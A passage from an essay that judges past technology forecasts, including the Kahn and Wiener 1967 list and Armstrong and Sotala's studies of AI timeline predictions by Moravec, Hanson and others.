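A fair standard for these writers is how well others have forecast over similar periods. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. According to Open Philanthropy, Richard Albright later had eight experts independently rate each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true. Fewer than half passed overall, but about 80% of those on computers and communications did, which Albright attributed to long, steady trends in cost and performance. Going by that list, a writer in the 1990s should have had a good chance of being right about the price of computing and a less than even chance on most other technologies.

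Predictions of when AI will arrive have a poorer record. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 of them and found that experts' predictions contradicted one another and were hard to tell apart from amateurs'. The most common prediction, regardless of when people made it, was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Moravec's date of 2017 was 19 years away when he wrote, and Hanson's date of 2025 was about 27 years away, just outside that range.

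Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than judgment alone. Hanson used models more than most of his rivals. Armstrong and Sotala treat conditional predictions separately from predictions of dates, and give as an example Hanson's account of a society where uploads arrive before other AI.
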